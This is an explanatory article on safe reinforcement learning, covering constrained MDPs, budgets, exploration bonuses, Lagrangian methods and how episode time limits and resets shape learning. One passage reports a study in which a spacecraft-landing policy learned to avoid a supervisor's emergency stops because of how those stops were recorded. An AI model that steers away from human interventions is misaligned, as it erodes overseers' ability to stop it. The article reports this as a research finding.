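# Episode length limits and exploration in safe reinforcement learning under resource constraints

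## What are episodes, exploration and budgets in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit, or budget, on harm such as collisions or on the use of resources such as energy, money or computing time. Training is usually divided into episodes, each of which starts afresh and is often stopped by the designer after a set number of steps. Episode length and the budget both affect exploration, in which the agent tries unfamiliar actions. A longer episode lets the agent reach more of the environment but gives it more time to exceed the budget, and a tight budget limits how much it can explore to find out what is safe.

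### States, actions, rewards and episodes

A robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office illustrates most of the ideas. The example comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's widely used textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The robot runs on a rechargeable battery, and its control program distinguishes only two charge levels, high and low. The charge level is the state, which is the information the agent uses to choose its next action. The possible actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, return to base and recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. Searching on a high charge is safe but may reduce the charge to low. Searching on a low charge may drain the battery completely, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

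This set-up is a Markov decision process (MDP), meaning that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. Whether this condition holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the designer left out the battery reading, the same search would succeed on some days and strand the robot on others, with nothing in the state to tell those days apart.

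A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "search when high, recharge when low". A policy may involve chance, as in "when low, search one time in ten and otherwise recharge". If the robot works in shifts of ten steps, each shift is an episode and its horizon, $H$, is 10. Termination is when an episode ends because the task itself is over, for example because the battery is flat and nobody replaces it. Truncation is when a time limit ends the episode. An agent that estimates future reward has to treat termination and truncation differently. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode, and the agent aims to maximize the expected return.

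Some tasks have no natural end, and a sum of rewards over endless steps can be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $k$ steps further on by $\gamma^k$. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. An undiscounted episode of 100 steps gives the same total, and so people speak of a discount of 0.99 as an effective horizon of about 100 steps. The edge is soft, though. The first 100 steps carry only about 63 per cent of the total weight, and a reward 300 steps away still counts for about 5 per cent of its face value.

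A discount factor can be interpreted as the probability that an episode continues after each step. If that probability is 0.99, the average episode lasts 100 steps, and the lecture notes *The Expected Discounted Sum Return Function* show that its expected undiscounted reward equals the expected reward of an endless episode discounted by 0.99 per step. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) extends this to any distribution of lengths with a finite mean by weighting the reward at step $h$ by the probability that the episode lasts at least $h$ steps. A fixed horizon is the special case where the weight is 1 up to step $H$ and 0 afterwards.

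The equivalence depends on chance alone setting the episode length. Mandal and colleagues' model draws the length at random at the start of the episode, regardless of the agent's behaviour, so the result doesn't cover a robot that can end its shift early by draining its battery. Their work also shows that the figure of 100 steps is only a rough guide. Over $T$ episodes, their learning algorithm plans $\log T/\log(1/\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is nearly 690 steps for 1,000 episodes and a discount of 0.99.

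### Exploration and optimism

The robot has to estimate how many cans a search turns up and how fast searching drains the battery, and it gets evidence only about the actions it takes. Suppose searching yields 3 cans a step on average and waiting yields 1. The robot has searched four times and, by bad luck, averaged only 0.75 cans. It has waited a hundred times and averaged 1. If it always took the action with the better record, it would wait from then on and never correct its low estimate for searching. Trying an action to learn about it is exploration, and using the action that currently looks best is exploitation. Researchers usually measure how well an agent balances the two by its regret, the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy.

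Optimism is the standard way of forcing the issue. The agent adds to each action's estimated reward a bonus that is large when it has rarely tried the action. In the version by Strehl and Littman that *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes, the bonus is

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}},$$

where $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $w$ is a constant that comes out of the theory. The square root reflects how averages behave: the likely gap between an average of $N$ samples and the truth shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With a large enough constant, estimate plus bonus almost always lies above the true value. Take $w=6$. Searching now scores $0.75+6/\sqrt{4}=3.75$ and waiting scores $1+6/\sqrt{100}=1.6$, so the robot searches again and soon corrects its unlucky start.

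The method works because the robot corrects its optimistic mistakes by acting on them. If an action is as good as its inflated score, the robot gains by taking it. If it is worse, each further try shrinks the bonus until the score comes down. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that, in general, the effect of optimism fades as the agent resolves its uncertainty, and its policy approaches the best one. In a task with many steps, the agent adds the bonus to the reward before it plans, so a bonus can make a whole sequence of steps look worthwhile. For example, the robot must run its charge down before it can learn what searching does on a low charge, and a bonus on searching in that state gives it a reason to do so. If the episode is too short for the charge to run down, the robot cannot reach that state, however large the bonus.

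*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces the word "bonus" to a 1990 paper by Sutton. Visit counting has since spread well beyond small tables of states, and *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a related bonus to train language models. The best-known alternative is posterior sampling, in which the agent randomly draws a guess at how the environment works, with probability proportional to how well the guess fits the data, and acts for an episode as if that guess were true.

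### The constrained Markov decision process

Sutton and Barto's robot receives a reward of −3 when its battery runs flat, a penalty that someone has to choose and that cancels the reward for collecting three cans. Ray, Achiam and Amodei give two reasons against handling safety this way in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the Safety Gym test suite. First, nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Second, even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy doesn't require the agent to act safely while it is still learning.

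The main alternative keeps the harm in a separate account. At each step the agent receives a reward and also incurs a cost, and the designer sets a budget $b$ for the total cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le b,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything chance might do while the agent follows $\pi$. The amount by which cost exceeds the budget is the violation. The framework owes its standard treatment to Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The objectives Altman had in mind, on the description that Routledge gives of the book, were things like delays, losses and throughput, and one chapter deals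 with a queue at a single server.

To illustrate the definition, suppose the robot's shift lasts ten steps and its battery can't run out in that time, so there is only one state. Each step spent searching yields 3 cans and uses 2 units of charge, while each step spent waiting yields 1 can and uses none. The operator allows an average of 7 units per shift. Searching three times and waiting for the other seven steps uses 6 units and yields 16 cans. Searching four times would use 8 units, which is over the budget. If the robot searches three times and tosses a coin to decide whether to search a fourth time, it uses 7 units and collects 17 cans on average, the most that any policy within the budget can achieve.

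Half of those shifts use 8 units. The CMDP permits this because its budget applies to the average over episodes, not to each one. It is therefore the wrong formulation for an operator whose battery holds only 7 units. Ray and colleagues list variants that come closer to a hard limit, including a cap on the probability that total cost passes some level, a cap on average cost in the worst fraction of episodes, and a separate limit for each state. Most of the theory, however, concerns the average.

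### Occupancy measures and the linear program

With one state, the best policy is easy to find by hand. With many states, the expected reward is a nonlinear function of the policy, because the probability of reaching a given state at step 8 involves products of the action probabilities at steps 1 to 7. A change of variables makes the problem linear. The policy gives the probability of taking action $a$ when in state $s$, and we replace it with the occupancy measure $q_h(s,a)$, the probability of being in $s$ and taking $a$ at step $h$. Expected reward is then the sum of $q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)$ over all steps, states and actions, and expected cost is the same sum with $c_h$ in place of $r_h$, so both are linear in $q$.

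Not every table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The probabilities must be consistent from step to step, and these conditions are linear as well. The whole CMDP becomes a linear program, here in the form that Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, set out, with reward to maximise where they have a loss to minimise:

$$\max_{q\ge 0}\ \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)\le b,$$

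$$\sum_a q_1(s,a)=\mu(s),\qquad \sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}p_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a')\ \text{ for } h\ge 2.$$

Here $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the starting states, and $p_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving to $s$ after taking $a'$ in $s'$. The last condition requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there from the step before. Once a solver has found the best $q$, the policy is $\pi_h(a\mid s)=q_h(s,a)/\sum_{a'}q_h(s,a')$. For the original robot, with two charge levels and five permitted pairs of state and action, a ten-step shift gives 50 unknowns, 20 equations for the state probabilities and one budget constraint, which any computer can solve quickly.

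The linear program also explains the coin toss. A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of the region its constraints allow. Without the budget line, the corners correspond to policies that never randomise, so an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy of this kind. The budget line cuts through the region and creates new corners partway along the edges between old ones. Each new corner is a mixture of two policies that never randomise. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that, in the discounted case with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. The can-collecting robot, with one budget, randomises at one step out of ten.

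In a constrained MDP, the best action in one state depends on how much of the budget the policy uses in the others, so the usual method of working backwards from the last step and picking the best action in each state fails. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a small example. An agent starts either on the left, where moving right earns a point on the main reward but loses a point on a second score, or on the right, where it earns a point on both. The second score must not be negative on average, and only the first step counts. If half of all episodes start on the left, the agent can always move. If 80 per cent do, it must stay put in three quarters of those episodes, and if all of them do, it must never move. The best behaviour on the left changes because episodes that start on the right contribute fewer points to the average second score.

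According to the same post, an operator may find it hard to account for a decision made at random. But ruling out randomisation makes the problem harder to solve, since deciding whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently for all large problems.

### The Lagrangian method

Linear programs grow with the number of states, and a robot with a camera has far too many states to list. Most practical algorithms use a Lagrangian method instead, which puts a price $\lambda$ on cost and adjusts it. With $R(\pi)$ for the expected reward and $C(\pi)$ for the expected cost of a policy, the problem becomes

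$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-b\big).$$

For any fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the constrained problem becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r-\lambda c$. The algorithm starts with a low $\lambda$, improves the policy for that reward, and compares the policy's cost with the budget. It raises $\lambda$ if the cost is over budget, lowers it if the cost is under, and repeats. Efroni and colleagues describe this as a game between two players, one choosing the policy and the other choosing $\lambda$.

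For the simplified robot, a search is worth $3-2\lambda$ and a wait is worth 1, so the two are equal when $\lambda = 1$. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and changes after every shift by 0.05 times the difference between the units used and the budget of 7. In the first shift, the robot searches all ten times and uses 20 units, 13 over budget, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.65. It searches ten times again, and $\lambda$ rises to 1.30. Waiting is now worth more than searching, so the robot waits all shift, uses no units, and $\lambda$ falls to 0.95. The robot then returns to searching and settles into a cycle of 20 shifts, searching throughout 7 of them and waiting throughout the other 13. Over the cycle, it averages 7 units and 17 cans per shift, the most cans the budget allows, although each individual shift uses either 20 units or none.

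Fixing the price at its ideal value of 1 would not help, because searching and waiting are equally good at that price. Every policy is then optimal for the priced reward, including the one that uses 20 units. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general point that when the best policy has to randomise, the correct price alone does not identify it. In the post's simulation, which has one state and two actions, only whichever of the price and the policy was updated more slowly settled down. According to the post, nearly all CMDP learning papers that use two update speeds update the price more slowly, which in the simulation left the policy swinging between its extremes. One remedy is to mix the policies from many rounds of price adjustment, as the algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) does. For the robot, using the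 policy from a randomly chosen shift of the 20 in the cycle meets the budget on average. This mixture scores exactly as high in a CMDP as the coin-tossing policy, even though the mixture uses 20 units in 35 per cent of shifts.

### Slack, and learning about costs

The slack of a policy is the budget minus the policy's expected cost. Three searches leave a slack of 1 unit, and waiting all shift leaves 7. The largest slack that any policy achieves is the Slater constant,

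$$\zeta=\max_\pi\ \big(b-C(\pi)\big),$$

so for this robot $\zeta=7$. It measures how much room the task leaves for error. Suppose that merely staying switched on used 0.69 units a step. The most frugal policy would then use 6.9 units, $\zeta$ would be 0.1, and overestimating the standby drain by 2 per cent would make a feasible task look impossible.

Room for error matters because a learning agent has to estimate costs as well as rewards, and it must decide whether those estimates should err high or low. Efroni and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use optimistic estimates, in which the agent adds a bonus to the estimated reward and subtracts one from the estimated cost. A robot that happened to see two very draining searches and took them at face value might rule out searching and never learn that it is usually less draining. Subtracting a bonus keeps the best policy among those the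 robot still considers. The drawback is that the robot underestimates cost where it knows least, so it uses too much of its budget while it learns.

A pessimistic agent instead adds a margin to the estimated cost, or subtracts one from the budget, so that the true cost probably stays within bounds. This works only if some policy still fits the smaller budget, so the margin cannot exceed the Slater constant. Liu and colleagues combine optimism and pessimism. When the final policy must not exceed the budget at all, their algorithm keeps its optimistic cost estimates and compensates by aiming for a budget somewhat below $b$.

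### Safety after training and safety during it

The definition of a CMDP constrains the policy that solves the problem but places no condition on the policies a learning agent follows before reaching it. Ray and colleagues state that the framework characterises the policies that satisfy the constraints, but does not by itself describe how to satisfy them during exploration. Terms in the literature can obscure this limitation. Liu and colleagues, for example, use "strict feasibility" to mean that the policy the algorithm returns meets the budget with high probability, although the episodes used to learn it may have exceeded the budget.

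Measuring safety during training requires a separate sum over all the policies the agent used. One can sum cost minus budget over the episodes, so that episodes under budget offset those over it, or sum only the excesses. Over the robot's cycle of 20 shifts, the seven searching shifts each run 13 units over budget and the thirteen waiting shifts each run 7 units under. The signed total is $7\times13-13\times7=0$, while the excesses total 91 units. The signed total is a fair measure of the damage if the cost is an electricity bill, but not if it is the number of people the robot has run into, because shifts under budget don't undo collisions in other shifts. In that case, only the total of the excesses is suitable. Ray and colleagues recommend a measure that leaves out the budget, the average cost per step over all of training, and they report it separately from the cost of the final policy.

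No algorithm can guarantee that it will stay within the budget from the first episode if it assumes only the CMDP definition. Before its first shift, the robot has no data on which actions drain the battery, so any policy it picks might exceed the budget. A guarantee that covers training therefore requires the agent to have prior knowledge, such as one policy already known to be safe or a known safe action in every state.

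## How does a time limit change what the agent learns?

Suppose the can-collecting robot has one step of its ten-step shift left and its charge is low. If only the cans from this shift count, it has no reason to recharge, because it won't have time to use the charge. If the operator stops training episodes after ten steps but plans to run the robot all day, recharging at step 10 is as useful as recharging at step 3. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these two cases and give a remedy for each. When the limit is part of the task, the agent has to know how much time remains. When the limit is only a training convenience, used to restart the agent often and vary its experience, the agent's estimate of future reward has to include what it would earn after the cut-off.

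### Two update rules

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep an estimate $\hat v(s)$ of the value of each state, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect from that state on. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the algorithm computes a target $y$ and moves its estimate for $s$ slightly towards $y$. The target normally includes the algorithm's estimate for $s'$. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets the agent learn from each step before the episode ends.

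If the time limit is part of the task, the value depends on the state and on $k$, the number of steps left, counting the present one. The target is

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends, for whatever reason,}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s',k-1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Rewards after the episode ends don't count, so the target at the last step is just the reward $r$. At every earlier step, the target is $r$ plus the value of the next state with one fewer step left, discounted by $\gamma$. Pardo and colleagues call an agent time-aware if it knows $k$, the number of steps left.

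If the limit is a training convenience, the target is

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ends,}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit.}\end{cases}$$

In what Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping, the target is the reward $r$ alone only after a true ending, such as a fall. When the time limit cuts an episode off, the algorithm still adds $\gamma\,\hat v(s')$, its discounted estimate of what the agent would have gone on to earn.

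The common mistake is to treat every time limit as a true ending without including the time in the agent's observations. The value estimate for a state then moves towards $r$ when a visit falls on the last step and towards $r+\gamma\hat v(s')$ otherwise, so it settles at an average of the two. If one visit in $H$ falls on the last step, this has the same effect as multiplying the discount factor by $1-1/H$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=100$, the discount factor drops to about 0.98 and the effective horizon drops from 100 steps to about 50.

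The proportion of steps in a given state that hit the time limit also depends on how the agent behaves. An agent that stays in its starting state for the whole episode meets the limit there once in $H$ steps, while one that always leaves immediately never meets it there. The starting state's value therefore seems to change as the policy changes, although the environment stays the same.

### Agents without a clock

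Pardo and colleagues' Last Moment problem has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every step there brings a penalty of 1. The best plan is to stay in A until the final step and then jump.

A time-aware agent can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. With one step left, jumping earns 1 and staying earns 0. With two steps left, jumping earns 1 and then loses 1, for a total of 0, while staying leads to the one-step situation, which is worth 1. The same comparison favours staying at every earlier step. An agent without a clock must use the same rule in state A at every step. In a ten-step episode, always jumping scores $1-9=-8$ and never jumping scores 0. Pardo and colleagues conclude that such an agent can do no better than stay put. This is true for episodes of three or more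 steps, even if the agent can randomise, but in a two-step episode, jumping with probability 1/2 at each step scores 1/4 on average.

In the Last Moment problem, the agent needs to know how much time is left to act optimally. The Two-Goal Gridworld shows that lacking this information can also impair learning when the best policy doesn't need it. The agent starts on a random square of a grid. Reaching the top-right corner gives a reward of 50, and reaching the bottom-left corner gives 20. Each move has a penalty of 1, and staying still has none. The episode ends after three steps or when the agent reaches a goal. The best policy is to walk to a goal if one is at most three moves away and otherwise to stay put.

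Pardo and colleagues trained the agents with Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each state and builds its targets from the best next action. The agent without a clock correctly learned that a square next to the larger goal is worth 49. On squares further away, about one step in three was the last of its episode, so the next square's value entered the target only two times in three. With their discount factor of 0.99, each value is

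$$v=-1+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.99\times v_{\text{next}},$$

which gives 31.3 at two moves from the goal, 19.7 at three and 12.0 at four. The last figure should be 0, since no agent can cover four squares in three steps. On a five-by-five grid, the squares on the diagonal between the goals are four moves from both. The agent without a clock sets off from them towards the 50, pays for three moves and runs out of time. The time-aware agent stays where it is.

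The same agent also does badly if the three-step limit applies only during training. With unlimited time, it should usually walk to the 50 even when the 20 is nearer. For example, one square on the five-by-five grid is two moves from the 20 and six from the 50. Under the faulty rule, the estimated values of the two journeys are 11.5 and 3.6, so the agent goes to the 20. With partial-episode bootstrapping, they are 17.8 and 41.7, so it goes to the 50. No three-step episode contains the whole six-move journey, but episodes start all over the grid, and bootstrapping lets the agent combine what it learns from these shorter segments. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varied starting states when episodes are too short to cover the environment from a single starting state.

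### Why a deadline can make risk worthwhile

In the Queue of Cars task, the agent drives a car stuck in slow traffic, nine slots from its exit. At each step, it can stay in the queue, which has a 50 per cent chance of moving it forward one slot, or overtake, which has an 80 per cent chance of moving it forward but a 10 per cent risk of a collision that ends the episode. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise.

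Without a deadline, the agent should never overtake, since staying in the queue gets it to the exit eventually. A deadline changes the calculation. With one slot to go and one step left, queuing succeeds half the time and overtaking succeeds 80 per cent of the time. With two steps left, the agent can queue first and overtake only if it has to, which succeeds with probability $0.5+0.5\times0.8=0.90$. Overtaking at once and trying again if the car neither advances nor crashes gives $0.8+0.1\times0.8=0.88$. Continuing backwards in this way gives the best action and the resulting chance of arriving in time:

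| Steps left | One slot to go | Two slots to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | overtake, 80% | too late |
| 2 | queue, 90% | overtake, 64% |
| 3 | queue, 95% | overtake, 78% |
| 4 | queue, 97.5% | queue, 87% |

Taking risks can be worthwhile here because a crash and a late arrival earn the same reward, so an agent that is likely to be late has little to lose by crashing. In the extreme case, with nine slots and nine steps, the agent has to advance at every step. If it always overtakes, it reaches the exit in 13 per cent of episodes, compared with 0.2 per cent if it queues, but it crashes before falling behind schedule in 43 per cent of episodes.

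A separate collision budget would limit this. If every episode began one slot from the exit with one step left, and the budget allowed an average of 0.05 collisions per episode, the agent could overtake in half of the episodes and would arrive in 65 per cent of them.

Pardo and colleagues trained agents on the full task with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate values. The time-aware agent learned to take more or less risk depending on the time and distance left. Agents that could not observe the remaining time each settled on a fixed mixture of queuing and overtaking. The mixture depended on the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a training run.

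*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point with a race. If the race is over after a set number of laps, a driver loses nothing by crossing the line on a path that would end in a crash moments later. If the last lap is only where the simulation stops, the agent should drive as though the race continued, which is slower over those laps but safer. How much risk the agent takes near the end therefore depends on how the designer labels the ending, even if the reward at every step is the same.

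### Experiments on simulated robots

To test time-awareness, Pardo and colleagues ran PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps, using the same ten random seeds throughout. The time-aware agents differed only in having one extra input, the remaining time on a scale from −1 to 1. This input made performance significantly better and more stable. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ordinary agents often kept up at first and then levelled off, for example on the walking tasks Walker2d and Humanoid. As they learned to stay upright, they reached the time limit more often and so received more of the inconsistent targets. With no discounting, which gives full weight to the future rewards cut off by the time limit, the ordinary agents' training often diverged.

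Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, shows how the two objectives differ. With a 300-step limit, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, a "photo finish" that gained distance but would have ended in a fall. This suits a 300-step task but not a robot that has to keep going. With partial-episode bootstrapping, an agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time. The method also clearly outperformed ordinary PPO on a task of pushing a cube to one target after another, where training episodes lasted 50 steps and test episodes lasted 1,000.

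Other groups have found the same benefit with other algorithms and simulators. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) used the TD3 algorithm, with ten runs per experiment, and saw the largest gains on Ant and HalfCheetah, where the agent reaches the time limit more readily. For PPO on simulated legged robots, *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a gain in total reward of roughly 10 to 20 per cent on flat and rough ground, and adds that training can succeed without the correction.

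The size of the effect varies a good deal. Pardo and colleagues expect it to be small when agents rarely reach the limit, when the discount factor is low, or when something in the observations, such as distance travelled, already indicates the elapsed time. It can be large for algorithms that store past steps in a buffer and learn from them repeatedly, because the chance of reaching the limit in a given state changes with the policy, so old data become outdated. Zhang and Sutton had found that larger buffers badly hurt learning on a gridworld. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the problem on the same gridworld and nearly removed it by bootstrapping at the time limit.

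### Termination and truncation in software

For years, the most common software made the mistake easy. OpenAI Gym, a standard interface between simulated environments and learning algorithms, reported the end of an episode with a single signal, "done". A secondary field recorded whether a time limit had ended the episode, but many programmers didn't know about it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that, in July 2022, only one of the top four tutorials in a Google search for "DQN tutorial" handled time limits correctly. Gym version 0.26 and its successor, Gymnasium, replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". The developers rejected designs that would have let old programs run unchanged, because those programs would have kept ignoring the difference.

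With the new signals, both update rules fit in one line:

$$y=r+\gamma\,(1-\text{terminated})\,\hat v(s').$$

In this scheme, a time limit counts as termination if it is part of the task and as truncation if it is imposed from outside. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* adds that when the limit is part of the task, the agent must be able to observe the remaining time. The algorithm also needs to use the state just before the reset as $s'$, not the first state of the next episode. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* explains that the environment has returned that final observation directly since version 1.0.

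In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) treated the distinction as standard and dealt with its consequences when training legged robots with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience. A value estimate saved at the cut-off would become outdated as the policy and the estimator changed, so they saved the state before the reset and recomputed its value at each use. Their agents matched or beat PPO on seven robots, but the comparison tested this change together with several others, so it doesn't show how much this one contributed.

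Bootstrapping doesn't help while the value estimator is still untrained. In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) instead let the pretraining episodes run past the usual limit until discounting made the missing rewards negligible. For rewards of at most 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerated error of 1, their formula gives about 460 extra steps. Across 15 simulated tasks, the longer episodes reduced the number of steps needed to reach the target performance by 10.4 per cent.

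The clearest evidence that the label alone can change behaviour comes from Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. They fine-tuned a policy for landing a simulated spacecraft while a supervisor could press an emergency stop. In one test, stops carried no penalty, so the policy should not have changed. But recording each stop as a termination cut off all later reward, so the agent learned to avoid stops above all else and its landing success rate collapsed. The researchers therefore recorded stops as truncations. Some safe reinforcement learning methods use the same effect deliberately, by ending an episode when the agent exceeds its budget.

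### Estimates of future cost

Safe reinforcement learning algorithms often train a second estimator to predict future cost, using the same kind of target. A program that treats truncation as termination would therefore also count no costs after the time limit. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the experiments above measured the effect of time limits on reward, not cost.

A robot that has to work indefinitely and incurs a cost of 0.1 at every step has a discounted future cost of 10 if the discount factor is 0.99. If training episodes last 100 steps and one visit in 100 falls on the last step, the faulty rule gives an estimate of $0.1/(1-0.99\times0.99)\approx5.0$. If the budget for discounted cost is 7, the robot would appear to be 2 units under budget when it is actually 3 over. The estimate would be 9.1 with 1,000-step episodes, so shorter episodes make the error larger. The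 estimate of future reward would shrink in the same proportion, but the budget is fixed.

The opposite mistake can occur when the budget covers a single episode of fixed length. Bootstrapping past the end would then include costs that can never occur, making the agent too cautious. How much either error matters should depend on the algorithm. A Lagrangian method that sets its multiplier from the costs observed in training would still respond to overspending within those episodes, even if it misjudged which actions caused it. A method that compares the estimated cost with the budget would miss that overspending.

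*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) warns that an agent that underestimates cost may explore unsafe regions too much, but it addresses estimation error in general, not time limits. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the correct rule in its experiments, bootstrapping at time limits but not at true endings. Testing the inference would require training the same constrained agent with and without that rule and comparing the costs it incurs.

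## Do longer or shorter episodes help the agent explore?

Whether long or short episodes are better for exploration depends on the environment, where a reset puts the agent and how many resources the reset uses. A long episode gives the agent time to get far from its starting state. Bootstrapping lets the agent combine what it learns in short episodes, but only about states that at least one episode reaches. A short episode resets the agent sooner, which frees it if it is stuck and, if the starting states vary, gives it a new situation to learn from.

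### A corridor with a wall or a pit

Suppose an agent that has learned nothing yet moves at random along a corridor, going one step forward or back with equal probability. It starts at a closed end, where it can only step forward, and the goal is 20 steps away. The designer can afford 400 steps in total. In a single episode of 400 steps, the agent finds the goal about 63 per cent of the time. In an episode of 100 steps, it does so 9.2 per cent of the time, so the chance that at least one of four such episodes succeeds is

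$$1-(1-0.092)^4\approx 0.32.$$

The long episode works better because a random walk's typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so an episode a quarter as long gets only half as far. Each reset also returns the agent to the point furthest from the goal. With a limit below 20 steps, the agent can never reach the goal, however many episodes it has.

Now replace the wall with a pit, so that a step back from the start drops the agent into a hole it can't leave. Half of all episodes go wrong on the first move. Even with unlimited time, the agent would reach the goal before the pit only once in 21 attempts, and in a long episode it usually spends most of its steps at the bottom of the pit. The chance of finding the goal at least once in 400 steps is then:

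| Episodes | Wall behind the start | Pit behind the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 400 steps | 63% | 4.7% |
| 2 of 200 steps | 53% | 7.4% |
| 4 of 100 steps | 32% | 7.0% |
| 10 of 40 steps | 2.9% | 1.0% |

In the corridor with the pit, resets help up to a point because they give the agent another chance after a fall. Very short episodes fail in both corridors.

### Resets and learning

Unlike the agent in the corridor, the agents that Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) studied in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* learn from one episode to the next. In their first experiment, a Q-learning agent moved at random on a large grid whose goal was 40 steps from the start. At every step, it had a small fixed probability of being returned to the start. The agent kept what it had learned, and the jump itself did not affect its value estimates.

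Over 2,048 runs at each setting, moderate reset rates led to a near-optimal policy sooner than no resets. They also helped the learner more than they helped a random walker searching for the goal. Resets cut off long detours, so the agent reached the goal more often in a given number of steps. The successful trips were also more direct, so information about the reward spread back from the goal to the start in fewer episodes. Very frequent resets stopped the agent before it reached the goal, and on a smaller grid resets slowed learning.

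Zhou and colleagues found the same dependence on traps in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up speed. They created a deep trap by extending the valley on the side away from the goal, and gave a reward only at the goal. Intermediate reset rates then helped a neural-network agent find the goal more often and learn faster, while high rates interrupted the car as it built up speed. Resets didn't help in the standard valley. They also made little difference in the extended valley when every step carried a penalty, because the agent could then learn from the penalties before it first reached the goal.

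On the grid, resets at fixed intervals gave a larger best-case gain than random resets, but they helped over a narrower range of reset rates. A fixed limit cuts off every long detour, but if it is too short, it also cuts off every long successful trip. Random resets allow an occasional long episode.

An agent whose episodes vary in length has to plan for the occasional long one. Suppose the probability that an episode lasts at least $h$ steps is $1/h^2$. The mean length is only 1.64 steps, but almost a quarter of all steps come after the second, and one episode in 100 lasts ten steps or more. Mandal and colleagues point out that when lengths vary this widely, planning for the mean length fails, and planning for the longest episode likely to occur gives a loose guarantee. Their algorithm uses a planning length that grows with the number of episodes, $T$, and in this example is proportional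 to $T^{1/3}$. Its regret grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ when every step has the same chance of being the last. The average loss per episode shrinks towards zero in both cases, but more slowly when rare long episodes matter. The proof assumes a finite set of states and, as before, lengths that don't depend on the agent's behaviour.

### Cut-offs in experimental practice

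A short time limit can make an algorithm look better at exploring than it is. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with Mountain Car. The original versions had no early cut-off, and agents took a few thousand steps on average to finish their first episode. A later version stops every episode after 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues ran one neural-network algorithm, EQRC, with cut-offs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. With the shorter cut-offs, its scores were much better and varied much less between runs.

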